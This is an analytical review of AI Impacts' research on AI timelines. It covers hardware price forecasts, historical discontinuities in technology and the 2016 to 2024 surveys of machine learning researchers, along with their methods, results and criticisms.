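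He also reported that most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. As an example, he said computers had probably matched the power of a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that finds its own energy and works with others to build a home. Forecasters sometimes add years to a date based on hardware to allow for the difficulty of software, but every such adjustment he had seen looked like a guess.

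LeCun's account of the 2012 image recognition contest suggests the opposite. He said Hinton's team won with an old type of neural network, a few tricks and very efficient use of graphics processors (GPUs), which let them train the network in about a week on one machine. On this account, the software idea already existed but needed better hardware. Muehlhauser discussed the same kind of case and concluded more cautiously that it is hard to say how much credit belongs to hardware and how much to software. This is also a problem for Grace's figure of 50 to 100%, since subtracting the contribution of hardware assumes that the two contributions are separate.

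Muehlhauser thought the most important objection was that the method relies on too narrow a measure. Better algorithms or specialised chips can make a computer far more useful without increasing its operations per second. TEPS partly addresses this by including communication, but like FLOPS it does not capture better algorithms. Muehlhauser saw no clear way to extrapolate the improvements these measures leave out.

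AI Impacts agreed with much of this. In 2015 Grace wrote that there seemed to be no consensus on how important hardware is. In September 2016 she told Kumar that she was investigating how fast hardware prices were falling, how much hardware helps compared with algorithms, and how custom chips matter. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts also asked machine learning researchers about hardware's share of progress. Grace thought that AI would arrive later if hardware progress slowed.

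### Prices since 2015

The slowdown came quickly. In AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), the project estimated that prices were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, although the longer-term rate was still tenfold every four. Applying the slower rates to the 2015 TEPS calculation changes the dates far more than a different brain estimate does:

| Brain estimate | Tenfold cheaper every 4 years | Every 10 years | Every 16 years |
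|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 trillion TEPS | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
| 18 trillion TEPS | 2022 | 2032 | 2042 |
| 640 trillion TEPS | 2028 | 2047 | 2067 |
| 6,400 trillion TEPS | 2032 | 2057 | 2083 |

At the slowest rate a tenfold error in the brain estimate costs 16 years, so Muehlhauser's first objection becomes much stronger.

How well each rate held up depends on the chip and the precision of the arithmetic. In 2015 Grace put the price of a billion FLOPS at about $3. At the four-year rate, it should have fallen to about one cent in 2025 and half a cent in 2026. At the slower rates, it should have been 30 to 70 cents in 2025. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies use for AI, cost roughly $30,000 and does about 67 trillion FLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 45 cents per billion, which fits the slower rates. But AI developers mostly use less precise 16-bit arithmetic, in which the H100 is about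 15 times faster, and the price drops to three cents. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers released in January 2025 at $1,999, does a billion 32-bit FLOPS for about two cents.

The four-year forecast was too optimistic by a factor of two, three or 45, depending on the chip and the method of calculation. The gaming card makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. AI Impacts' 2017 range for cheap hardware went down to about three cents per billion FLOPS, so some hardware was probably far cheaper than $3 in 2015. Measured from three cents, the lowest price fell by less than half in seven years.

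The 2017 page also used a different brain estimate, 10¹⁶ to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, converted from AI Impacts' TEPS figures. AI Impacts reasoned that a buyer could pay up to $2.6 million for hardware that replaced a $100-an-hour worker for three years. At the launch price of the RTX 5090, enough cards cost about $190,000 for the low estimate and about $6.5 million for the high one, excluding electricity and the computers that hold the cards. Under the $2.6 million limit, human-level hardware had therefore arrived by 2025 on the low estimate but not on the high one.

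This agrees fairly well with AI Impacts' estimates of a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later. From the 30% estimate, AI Impacts reasoned that if hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should have arrived already or should arrive in the next few decades. It took the absence of human-level AI as some evidence that hardware mattered less.

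AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), last updated in December 2020, still gives the 2015 cost as the cost at "current prices". AI Impacts has added other hardware pages, including one on the total computing capacity of GPUs and similar chips in early 2023.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that algorithms were the largest omission. Algorithms that improve threefold every year improve tenfold about every two years, while AI Impacts thought that hardware took 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI measured the cost of training a model and AI Impacts wanted the cost of running one. But if Epoch AI's rate is even roughly right, someone who extrapolates hardware prices alone will miss most of the fall in the cost of a given result, and Grace's finding that algorithms matter at most as much as hardware doesn't hold for language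 models.

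## Sudden jumps in the history of technology

AI forecasts based on hardware prices assume that AI will keep improving at roughly its past pace. If AI jumped from weak to superhuman, neither hardware price trends nor the rate at which machines replace workers would be much help in predicting when. This is one reason Grace (2015) wanted to know early whether a jump was likely. AI Impacts looked for an answer in the history of other technologies. 80,000 Hours described this as finding the base rate, meaning how often any technology makes a big jump.

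### The debate behind the question

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about sudden AI progress in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and MIRI republished the exchange as a book in 2013. Yudkowsky thought that an intelligence explosion might take a single AI project from modest ability to far beyond human ability in weeks or hours. Hanson expected AI to improve through many separate innovations, which firms would trade and copy, so that no project got far ahead of the rest. He based his view on the history of innovation and economic growth, but Yudkowsky doubted that the past held a good precedent for a mind that rewrites itself.

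Neither MIRI nor FHI seems to have collected data on historical jumps before 2015. AI Impacts credits no earlier collection, although it thanked MIRI for the timeline predictions. Grace's study of algorithms for MIRI came closest, but it mostly measured average rates of progress. AI Impacts started its list of jumps in January 2015 with "a couple of really big jumps" and a longer set of unchecked suggestions.

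Grace listed several reasons why people expected a sudden jump in AI progress. Software may be unusually open to groundbreaking insights, and a new algorithm can be used without building a factory. Intelligence may also depend on a few simple ideas, and an AI might improve its own software much faster than human programmers could.

Yudkowsky had also compared AI to a nuclear pile. Little happens as workers add uranium until the pile reaches a critical mass, and then the chain reaction runs much faster than the workers can act. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) warned against confusing this with the sudden improvement in explosives from nuclear weapons. The pile illustrates how one device can change quickly, and older explosives also used chain reactions. The jump in explosives came from the move from chemical to nuclear energy, which has no obvious counterpart in AI.

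### How to measure a jump

A discontinuity is progress that arrives abruptly and far ahead of the previous trend. AI Impacts measures its size in years. A researcher works out how much a technology used to improve each year, divides the new improvement by that figure, and subtracts the years that had passed since the last record. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives numbers for suspension bridges that are easy to follow:

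1. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929. That is 388 metres in 103 years, or about 3.8 metres a year.
2. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres.
3. At 3.8 metres a year, 500 metres is about 132 years of progress.
4. Two years had passed since the last record, so the bridge was about 130 years early.

The subtraction in the last step matters when progress has stalled. If a technology does not improve for a century and then makes a century's progress at once, it has only caught up with its trend, so the method counts no discontinuity.

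AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It also calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the past trend was clear enough to make the new point surprising.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The calculation above assumes that the record bridge span grew in a straight line. Assuming that it grew by a fixed percentage each year gives a rate of about 1.1% before 1931 and puts the same bridge only about 54 years ahead of the trend, which makes it a moderate discontinuity instead of a large one.

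### Why nuclear weapons were so abrupt

Nuclear weapons are the largest robust jump the project found. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight, and by 1945 the best was about 4,500 times as powerful. In January, Grace estimated that the jump equaled about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. This fits the earlier trend, in which explosive power per kilogram had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, or about once every 550 years, before doubling more than eleven times in one step. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* later put the jump at about 7,000 years, and its other ways of fitting the trend all gave more than 3,000.

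In February, Grace (2015) tried to explain the size of the jump. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, and her table of materials has nothing in the thousandfold gap between the strongest chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear one. But a powerful new technology can start out weak. The first jet cars to beat petrol cars were only slightly faster, although jet engines could eventually make cars much faster. Grace argued that nuclear weapons could not start weak, because a bomb needs a critical mass to explode at all.

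A commenter replied that small nuclear weapons are possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which had the force of about 10 tons of TNT. Another reader thought Grace had meant power by weight. On that measure she was nearly right, since the Davy Crockett warhead weighed about 23 kilograms and was more than 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. But 400 is much less than 4,500, so a smaller first step was physically possible.

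Physics does not explain the timing either. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first test. Grace pointed out that even if bombs had improved gradually over those years, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress, at the earlier rate, every year. The United States spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on the project, and the discovery happened to come just before the largest war in history. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, the post's author called it a mistake to attribute the suddenness entirely to the physics of a supercritical mass. Uranium and plutonium were so scarce that engineers could not build the usual series of weak prototypes.

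### Were they cheaper explosives?

Energy per kilogram is only one way to measure an explosive. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, asked whether the first bombs were also better value for money. These are the estimates on AI Impacts' case page, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | about $10,400 |
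| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, with development costs | $111,000 |

By this measure the first nuclear weapons were no improvement, and with development costs included they were about ten times worse than TNT. The comparison favours the older explosives, possibly by a wide margin, because their figures cover only the explosive material and those for the atomic bombs include more of the cost. (Grace's post gives the bomb a yield of 200 kilotons, which is probably a slip. The case page uses 20, and only 20 fits the prices.)

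Grace guessed from this that progress is generally smoother on measures people care about more. If many people are trying to make explosives cheaper, they will find most of the small improvements as they become available. She also considered a simpler explanation, that people start every project as soon as it is worth the cost, so no project suddenly becomes a bargain. She rejected this for the bomb because even physicists had generally thought nuclear weapons impossible a few years earlier, so nobody had been waiting for them to become cheap enough to build.

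Christiano (2018), in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, accepted that nuclear weapons and firebombing had similar costs during the war, but estimated that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper for the same number of deaths. Some of his readers rejected cost as a measure. One noted that conventional bombing delivered more explosive power during the war but took whole campaigns to do it, and suggested measuring the time needed to destroy each target. On that measure, the atomic bomb would again look like a very large jump.

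### From two large cases to ten

High-temperature superconductors were the other large case in January 2015. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature rose slowly from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to around 30 in the 1980s, and physicists took the accepted theory to rule out much more. In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic could superconduct, and in 1987 a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, did so at over 90 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the earlier rate as 0.41 kelvin a year, which makes the jump equal to 140 years of earlier progress. Grace had estimated about 150 years in 2015 and close to 100 in 2016, so the size of the jump is uncertain by about half even though the temperatures are well recorded.

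AI Impacts offered to pay for more cases. In August 2015 Grace (2015), in *Introducing research bounties*, announced one reward for examples of abrupt technological progress and another for examples of people acting on a risk at least fifteen years ahead. AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 for a good example of a jump, and guessed that it would pay about $500 for an example as good as nuclear weapons. Ideally a jump would be more than 20 times a normal year's progress, take less than a year and concern a broad category of technology. Hsu (2015) reported the offer in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, for *Discover* magazine. The offer closed in November 2016, and in April 2020 AI Impacts was still arranging to pay people who had earned a reward.

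By September 2016 the search had found few large jumps. Grace told Kumar that nuclear weapons were the only case substantially above 100 years. Apart from these and superconductors, the technologies she had studied showed either no jump or one of about 10 to 30 years. She concluded that big jumps were fairly rare and that people should not expect them by default.

The final count was higher. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends, or 38 by the count in her own summary, and found ten events that caused large robust discontinuities:

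| Event | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
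| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. Grace expected many small errors in the data but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

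AI Impacts also divided the number of large robust jumps in each trend by its years of data. The average rate was 0.1% a year, or one jump in a thousand years, which gives a single trend about a 3% chance of a large jump over thirty years. The few jumps that happened were so big that they supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Pooling the years of every trend gives a rate of only about 0.02% a year, but a few trends with thousands of years of poor data pull that figure down.

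Grace now thought large jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". She had treated the difficulty of finding examples as evidence that few existed, but later found many where she wasn't looking for them.

Grace also noticed that jumps often mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. If the pattern is real, people who see a jump in AI should expect more fast progress instead of a return to the old pace. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking.

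### How long machines take to pass through the human range

A sudden jump to superhuman AI would be more likely if the range of human ability were narrow. The argument for a narrow range is that the least and most intelligent people have almost identical brains, so a machine that matched the least intelligent would soon surpass everyone. Grace discussed this argument in two posts in January 2015, which AI Impacts lists as "Making or breaking a thinking machine" and "The slow traversal of 'human-level'".

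In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Grace said that machines often take decades to cross the human range in a particular skill. She gave the example of chess, where early programs played at roughly amateur level and took something like fifty years of gradual progress to reach superhuman play. She had looked at other skills only "at a glance".

The chess figures in her 2013 study fit this. Programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, and at that rate it would take 28 years to go from a decent amateur's rating of around 1,400 to a world champion's of around 2,800. Her fifty-year figure includes the time when programs were much weaker than a decent amateur.

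Driving also fits this pattern. In 2004, the best entry in a US government contest for driverless vehicles covered about seven miles of a desert course of roughly 150. About twenty years later, in 2025, Waymo reported from its own data that its driverless taxis had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the cities where they operated.

Competitive programming does not fit this pattern at all. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had an estimated rating of 808 on the contest site Codeforces, better than about 11% of competitors, while its later model o3 had a rating of 2,724, better than 99.8%. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven. If AI began crossing the range of human performance with GPT-4o, the crossing took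 about sixteen months. If it began in 2022 with DeepMind's AlphaCode, which did about as well as the median competitor, it took between three and four years.

Contest problems are short and easy to mark, so they may favour machines. Grace claimed only that slow crossings were common, and one fast crossing doesn't refute that. But a forecaster in 2021 who expected programming to progress as chess had would have been wrong by decades.

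OpenAI's rating rose steeply over several models, from 808 to 1,258, 1,673 and then 2,724, rather than in a single jump. AI Impacts measured only departures from the trend, but people affected by AI may care more about how many months the rise took.

### Objections and replies

AI Impacts (2019) explained that the project had gathered around ninety suggestions of trends to study from the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts and Google Images searches for abrupt graphs. About fifty were still unexamined or unfinished. The project did not choose trends at random because it aimed to see how easily large jumps could be found and when they happen, and because good data is too scarce for a proper sample. Since it was looking for jumps, it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common they are. Some errors lead it to undercount jumps, however, since it studied many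 trends for only part of their history.

Sempere responded to AI Impacts' call for more cases with an independent study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. In that call, AI Impacts named Go as a particularly important case to check, adjusting for hardware, because of the recent success of Go programs. Go is not among the 21 finished case studies of 2020.

Whether a technology made a sudden jump can depend on how progress is measured, most clearly in the case of nuclear weapons. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was a 2,085-year jump for a 140-character message, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ships had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years early if their growth had been accelerating as it had for Royal Navy ships until then.

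AI Impacts' data partly supports Grace's reply that progress is smoother on measures people care about. Measures of a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while measures close to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, averaged 0.3. But the data included only six measures close to a product's purpose and three of overall value, so the difference could be smaller than it looks.

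Measuring jumps in years also makes large ones almost impossible in a fast-moving field. At 50 Elo points a year, a hundred-year jump in chess would be 5,000 points, which is more than the distance from a beginner to the best program. A program that went overnight from amateur to world champion would be about 28 years early, which AI Impacts would class as a moderate jump. Chess had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018, which is better evidence of smooth progress than the lack of a hundred-year jump. The project's only other AI case was AlexNet, the neural network with which Hinton's team won the 2012 image contest. It was less than ten years ahead of the trend, but the trend was two years old.

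People who expect a sudden jump in AI can also object that AI differs from bridges and explosives. AI Impacts uses history only as a starting point, to be revised with evidence about AI itself. It also tested some of the reasons people give for expecting a jump. For example, if jumps come from basic discoveries, they should be more common in basic physics, but the eight physics trends were not especially prone to jumps.

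A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that nuclear weapons are a poor guide to software. The United States tested a bomb in 1945 but could not mass-produce bombs until after 1950, whereas anyone can copy a finished program at once. A jump in software could therefore affect the world sooner than an equal jump in hardware, even if software jumps are no more common.

The most useful lesson from the historical cases may be that steady progress can cause a sudden jump when a technology crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they could, in 1919, the record rose at once by an amount that reflected years of gains in speed. It jumped again in 1957 with ballistic missiles, which must travel extremely fast to go that far at all. Grace thought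 that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the 1957 jump. AI might follow the same pattern if it improves steadily at many tasks but is too unreliable to do a whole job alone. Its economic value could then rise suddenly when it becomes reliable enough, and measurements of reliability might give some warning.

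## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts spent much of 2015 collecting other people's surveys, and in 2016 it ran its own. In March, Grace asked readers of the project's blog to suggest concrete tasks to include in the questionnaire. Researchers filled it in between 3 May and 28 June, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results.

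The paper has five authors. John Salvatier worked for AI Impacts, Owain Evans for FHI, and Baobao Zhang for Yale's political science department. Grace listed affiliations with both AI Impacts and FHI, and Allan Dafoe with FHI and Yale. They thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work, and FHI, FLI and the Open Philanthropy Project for supporting it. MIRI appears only in the references, as the publisher of Grace's study of algorithms. FHI was therefore the partner from the earlier period that took part in this survey, and its researchers had already worked on two similar ones.

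### Whom to ask

Grace and colleagues set out to invite everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, rather than polling people at AGI conferences. They contacted 1,634 people. With this approach, the organisers did not decide who counted as an expert, and junior researchers had the same say as famous ones, unlike with the list of most-cited authors that Muehlhauser had proposed.

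The rule does not remove the bias in who enters the field, and it covers machine learning rather than the whole of AI. On the second point, the paper cites a 2017 survey in which Toby Walsh asked a wider range of specialists an almost identical question. The median date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. The paper gives its own date as 2057 for this comparison, although its main result works out at 2061, and it does not explain the difference. Both dates are close to Walsh's medians.

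The 2016 invitation left out the survey's content and goals, because mentioning human-level AI would attract people with strong views about it and put off sceptics such as Hubert Dreyfus. The team also kept the survey to about 12 minutes, promised confidentiality and paid people for completing it.

Grace and colleagues compared public information about 406 respondents and 399 people who had not replied. (The paper counts 352 respondents everywhere else and does not explain the larger figure.) Respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,740 on average against 4,530). The paper calls such differences small. They probably did little to bias the forecasts, because neither seniority nor citations predicted when a researcher expected human-level AI.

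### What to ask

Grace and colleagues adapted Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI by removing the vague word "most". In the 2016 survey, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

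The 2016 definition is clearer than the older one and much harder to meet. A machine that outperformed people at everything except plumbing would count as HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition but not under Grace's. The 2016 dates should therefore be later than Müller and Bostrom's even if both groups of respondents held the same views.

The survey also covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, and four occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. Respondents expected AI to manage 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, so their forecasting ability could be tested fairly soon.

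Earlier surveys had usually named a probability and asked for a year. The 2016 survey randomly assigned each respondent to one of two forms:

- **Fixed probability.** By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI?
- **Fixed years.** What is the chance of HLMI within 10, 25 and 50 years?

Both forms ask for the same forecast. Someone who gives 2050 as the year by which there is a 50% chance should also say "50%" when asked for the chance by 2050. If people's answers depend on the form, they don't have a single settled forecast to report.

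The team developed the questions by interviewing machine learning researchers and then ran pilots, including one on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers also gave different answers to the two forms, which makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to AI researchers.

### From individual answers to one curve

Each respondent supplied three points, and the paper reports a single date. Grace and colleagues got from one to the other in four steps:

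1. Take one person's three points, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.
2. Fit a smooth curve to them, showing that person's probability for every year. The curve belongs to the gamma family, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, and the team chose the one with the smallest squared error.
3. For each year *t*, average the curves of all *N* people: *P*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*_N(*t*)) / *N*.
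4. Find the year in which *P*(*t*) reaches 50%.

If three people put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50% and the headline figure is 45 years, though only one of them gave a 50% chance.

Averaging affects the early part of the curve most. Suppose one in ten respondents is certain that HLMI will come within nine years and the rest are certain that it won't. The average is 10%, which looks like mild optimism across the field but comes entirely from a tenth of the respondents. The gamma curve also distorts the forecasts because it always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that there is a real chance HLMI will never exist.

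Müller and Bostrom had reported the median of people's answers, a different kind of summary, which is another reason the 2016 date isn't strictly comparable with theirs. In December 2024 AI Impacts published a report by Tom Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, on the judgement calls in fitting and combining the curves.

### What the researchers expected

The survey drew 352 responses, a rate of 21%. The respondents' combined forecast gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 9 years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061.

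The largest difference between groups was geographical. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Many of the Asian respondents worked elsewhere by then, so the difference doesn't simply reflect where people were employed. The paper doesn't explain it, but it affects the headline date, because a conference with more authors from China and fewer from the United States would have produced an earlier date from the same opinions.

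Two-thirds of respondents thought machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers, and 10% said the first half. A much smaller share of the people in Robin Hanson's poll had seen any speeding up. However, the median career in the 2016 sample was six years, so a typical respondent's second half began around 2013, just after Hinton's team won the image recognition contest.

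Respondents gave a median probability of 10% that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI, the kind of rapid gain that Yudkowsky had argued was likely. The median probabilities were 20% for an "extremely good" long-run effect on humanity and 5% for an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction.

### What the wording did to the date

A separate group of respondents forecast the "full automation of labor", which the survey defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, or by about 2138.

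That is 77 years after HLMI, which makes little sense. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. One likely reason for the gap is that this group first had to give dates for the four occupations and consider which jobs would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular job, such as a surgeon's, may make people more doubtful than picturing "every task".

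The difference between the two question forms is smaller, at roughly a decade. In a June 2017 blog post, Grace gave the plain medians. People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance said 40 years, while people asked for the chance of HLMI in 40 years said 30%. The paper plots a curve for each form but doesn't state the distance between them. If one form gives about 40 years and the average of both gives 45, the other must give something near 50.

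Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form of the question produces better forecasts, and averaged the two. They left out the answers about full automation, which would have made the headline date later. Grace (2022) admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which reported the project's next survey, that leaving out those answers biased the result.

The year 2061 therefore comes from the answers to one of two nearly equivalent questions, and the answers to the other give a date in the next century. The 45-year figure also doesn't show how much individuals disagreed. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace wrote that there seems to be little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should treat them as rough estimates. She listed the wide disagreement among respondents as one of the limitations.

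The 2017 paper is somewhat more hopeful. It acknowledges that a long study of political experts found them less accurate than crude extrapolation. But it also argues that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and that the average of many guesses is usually more accurate than one picked at random. Neither argument helps much with the wording problem, because averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias that the question creates in everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects and selection bias among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

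### Ten years of the task forecasts

Many of the task forecasts have now come due. The table compares the year in which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of managing a task with what has happened since:

| Task | 50% year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
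| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Missed; robots that could fold mixed laundry in 2024 were slower than people |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 but did not reliably beat the very best |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual test set in 2020 |
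| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got the top mark in an advanced school exam in US history, which includes essays |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems |

Respondents gave each milestone even odds of arriving by these dates, so some dates should turn out too early and others too late. But the errors have a pattern. Respondents set dates that were a few years too late for games, code and essays, about 25 years too late for competition mathematics, and too early for laundry. They seem to have underestimated how capable language models would become and how hard it is for a robot to handle cloth.

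The seven tasks have fairly clear outcomes, so they can't show how accurate the forecasts for all 32 were. Others are harder to judge, such as doing telephone banking as well as human operators "without annoying customers more than humans". The forecast for that task was 2024, and people who have used such systems may disagree about whether it came true.

The forecasts for occupations are harder to score, since automating an occupation means automating all of its work. Respondents expected truck driving to be automated by 2027, retail work by 2031 and surgery by 2053. In 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in trucks driven by its software, but driving one route in good conditions is well short of the whole job.

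Respondents expected their own job to be automated last. Those who had studied in Europe forecast that this would take 80 years, compared with 109 for those who had studied in Asia and 124 for those who had studied in North America. The Asian figure is slightly longer than the same group's forecast for automating every occupation. Both forecasts can't be right, which is another reason to distrust the exact numbers.

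Recent evidence suggests that a century is too long a forecast for automating AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) covered a report by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, METR concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Doubling the pace of research is also far short of replacing the researchers. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, AI has become a large part of the work within ten years of the forecast.

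### The later rounds

In 2019 Zhang and other researchers surveyed a similar group, but they reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts therefore considers much of that survey not directly comparable with its own. The project has repeated the 2016 survey three times, with almost identical questions:

| Fielded | Invited | Analysed | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
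|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. The wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. (The paper on the 2023 round implies a 2022 date of 2060, which would make the shift one year.) The date for full automation moved 26 years later. A shift that large in the opposite direction seems unlikely to reflect a considered change of mind, and it suggests that answers to that question are unstable.

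The large shift in researchers' forecasts came in the roughly fifteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its release probably changed more researchers' expectations at once than anything else in that period.

The sample changed at the same time. In 2022 the project invited only authors from NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, some of which cover AI more broadly. The wider pool probably explains little of the change in the date, because researchers from the added venues gave answers similar to those from the original two. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions stayed nearly the same.

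The fourth round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that the team received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The HLMI date had moved five years earlier, to 2042. The date for full automation was still 56 years later, and the team said it was unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

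AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* can't be right in calling its survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, because the project's 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its participants.

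Across the four rounds, the predicted wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Only eight years of that drop are due to the passing of time. The framing problem affects this comparison less than it affects any single date, because any bias from a question's wording should be similar in each round. The shift toward earlier dates is therefore better evidence of what researchers believe than the 2042 forecast is, though their beliefs may have moved too little or too much.

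### Criticisms and replies

Most criticism has concerned the 2023 round and its questions about extinction. That year the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and newspapers reported it as a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, criticizes the wording of the question and the project's ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat preventing AI catastrophe as a leading priority.

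AI Impacts concedes that the wording covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction. Some respondents wrote in about other disasters, and Grace suspects the share for literal extinction is low.

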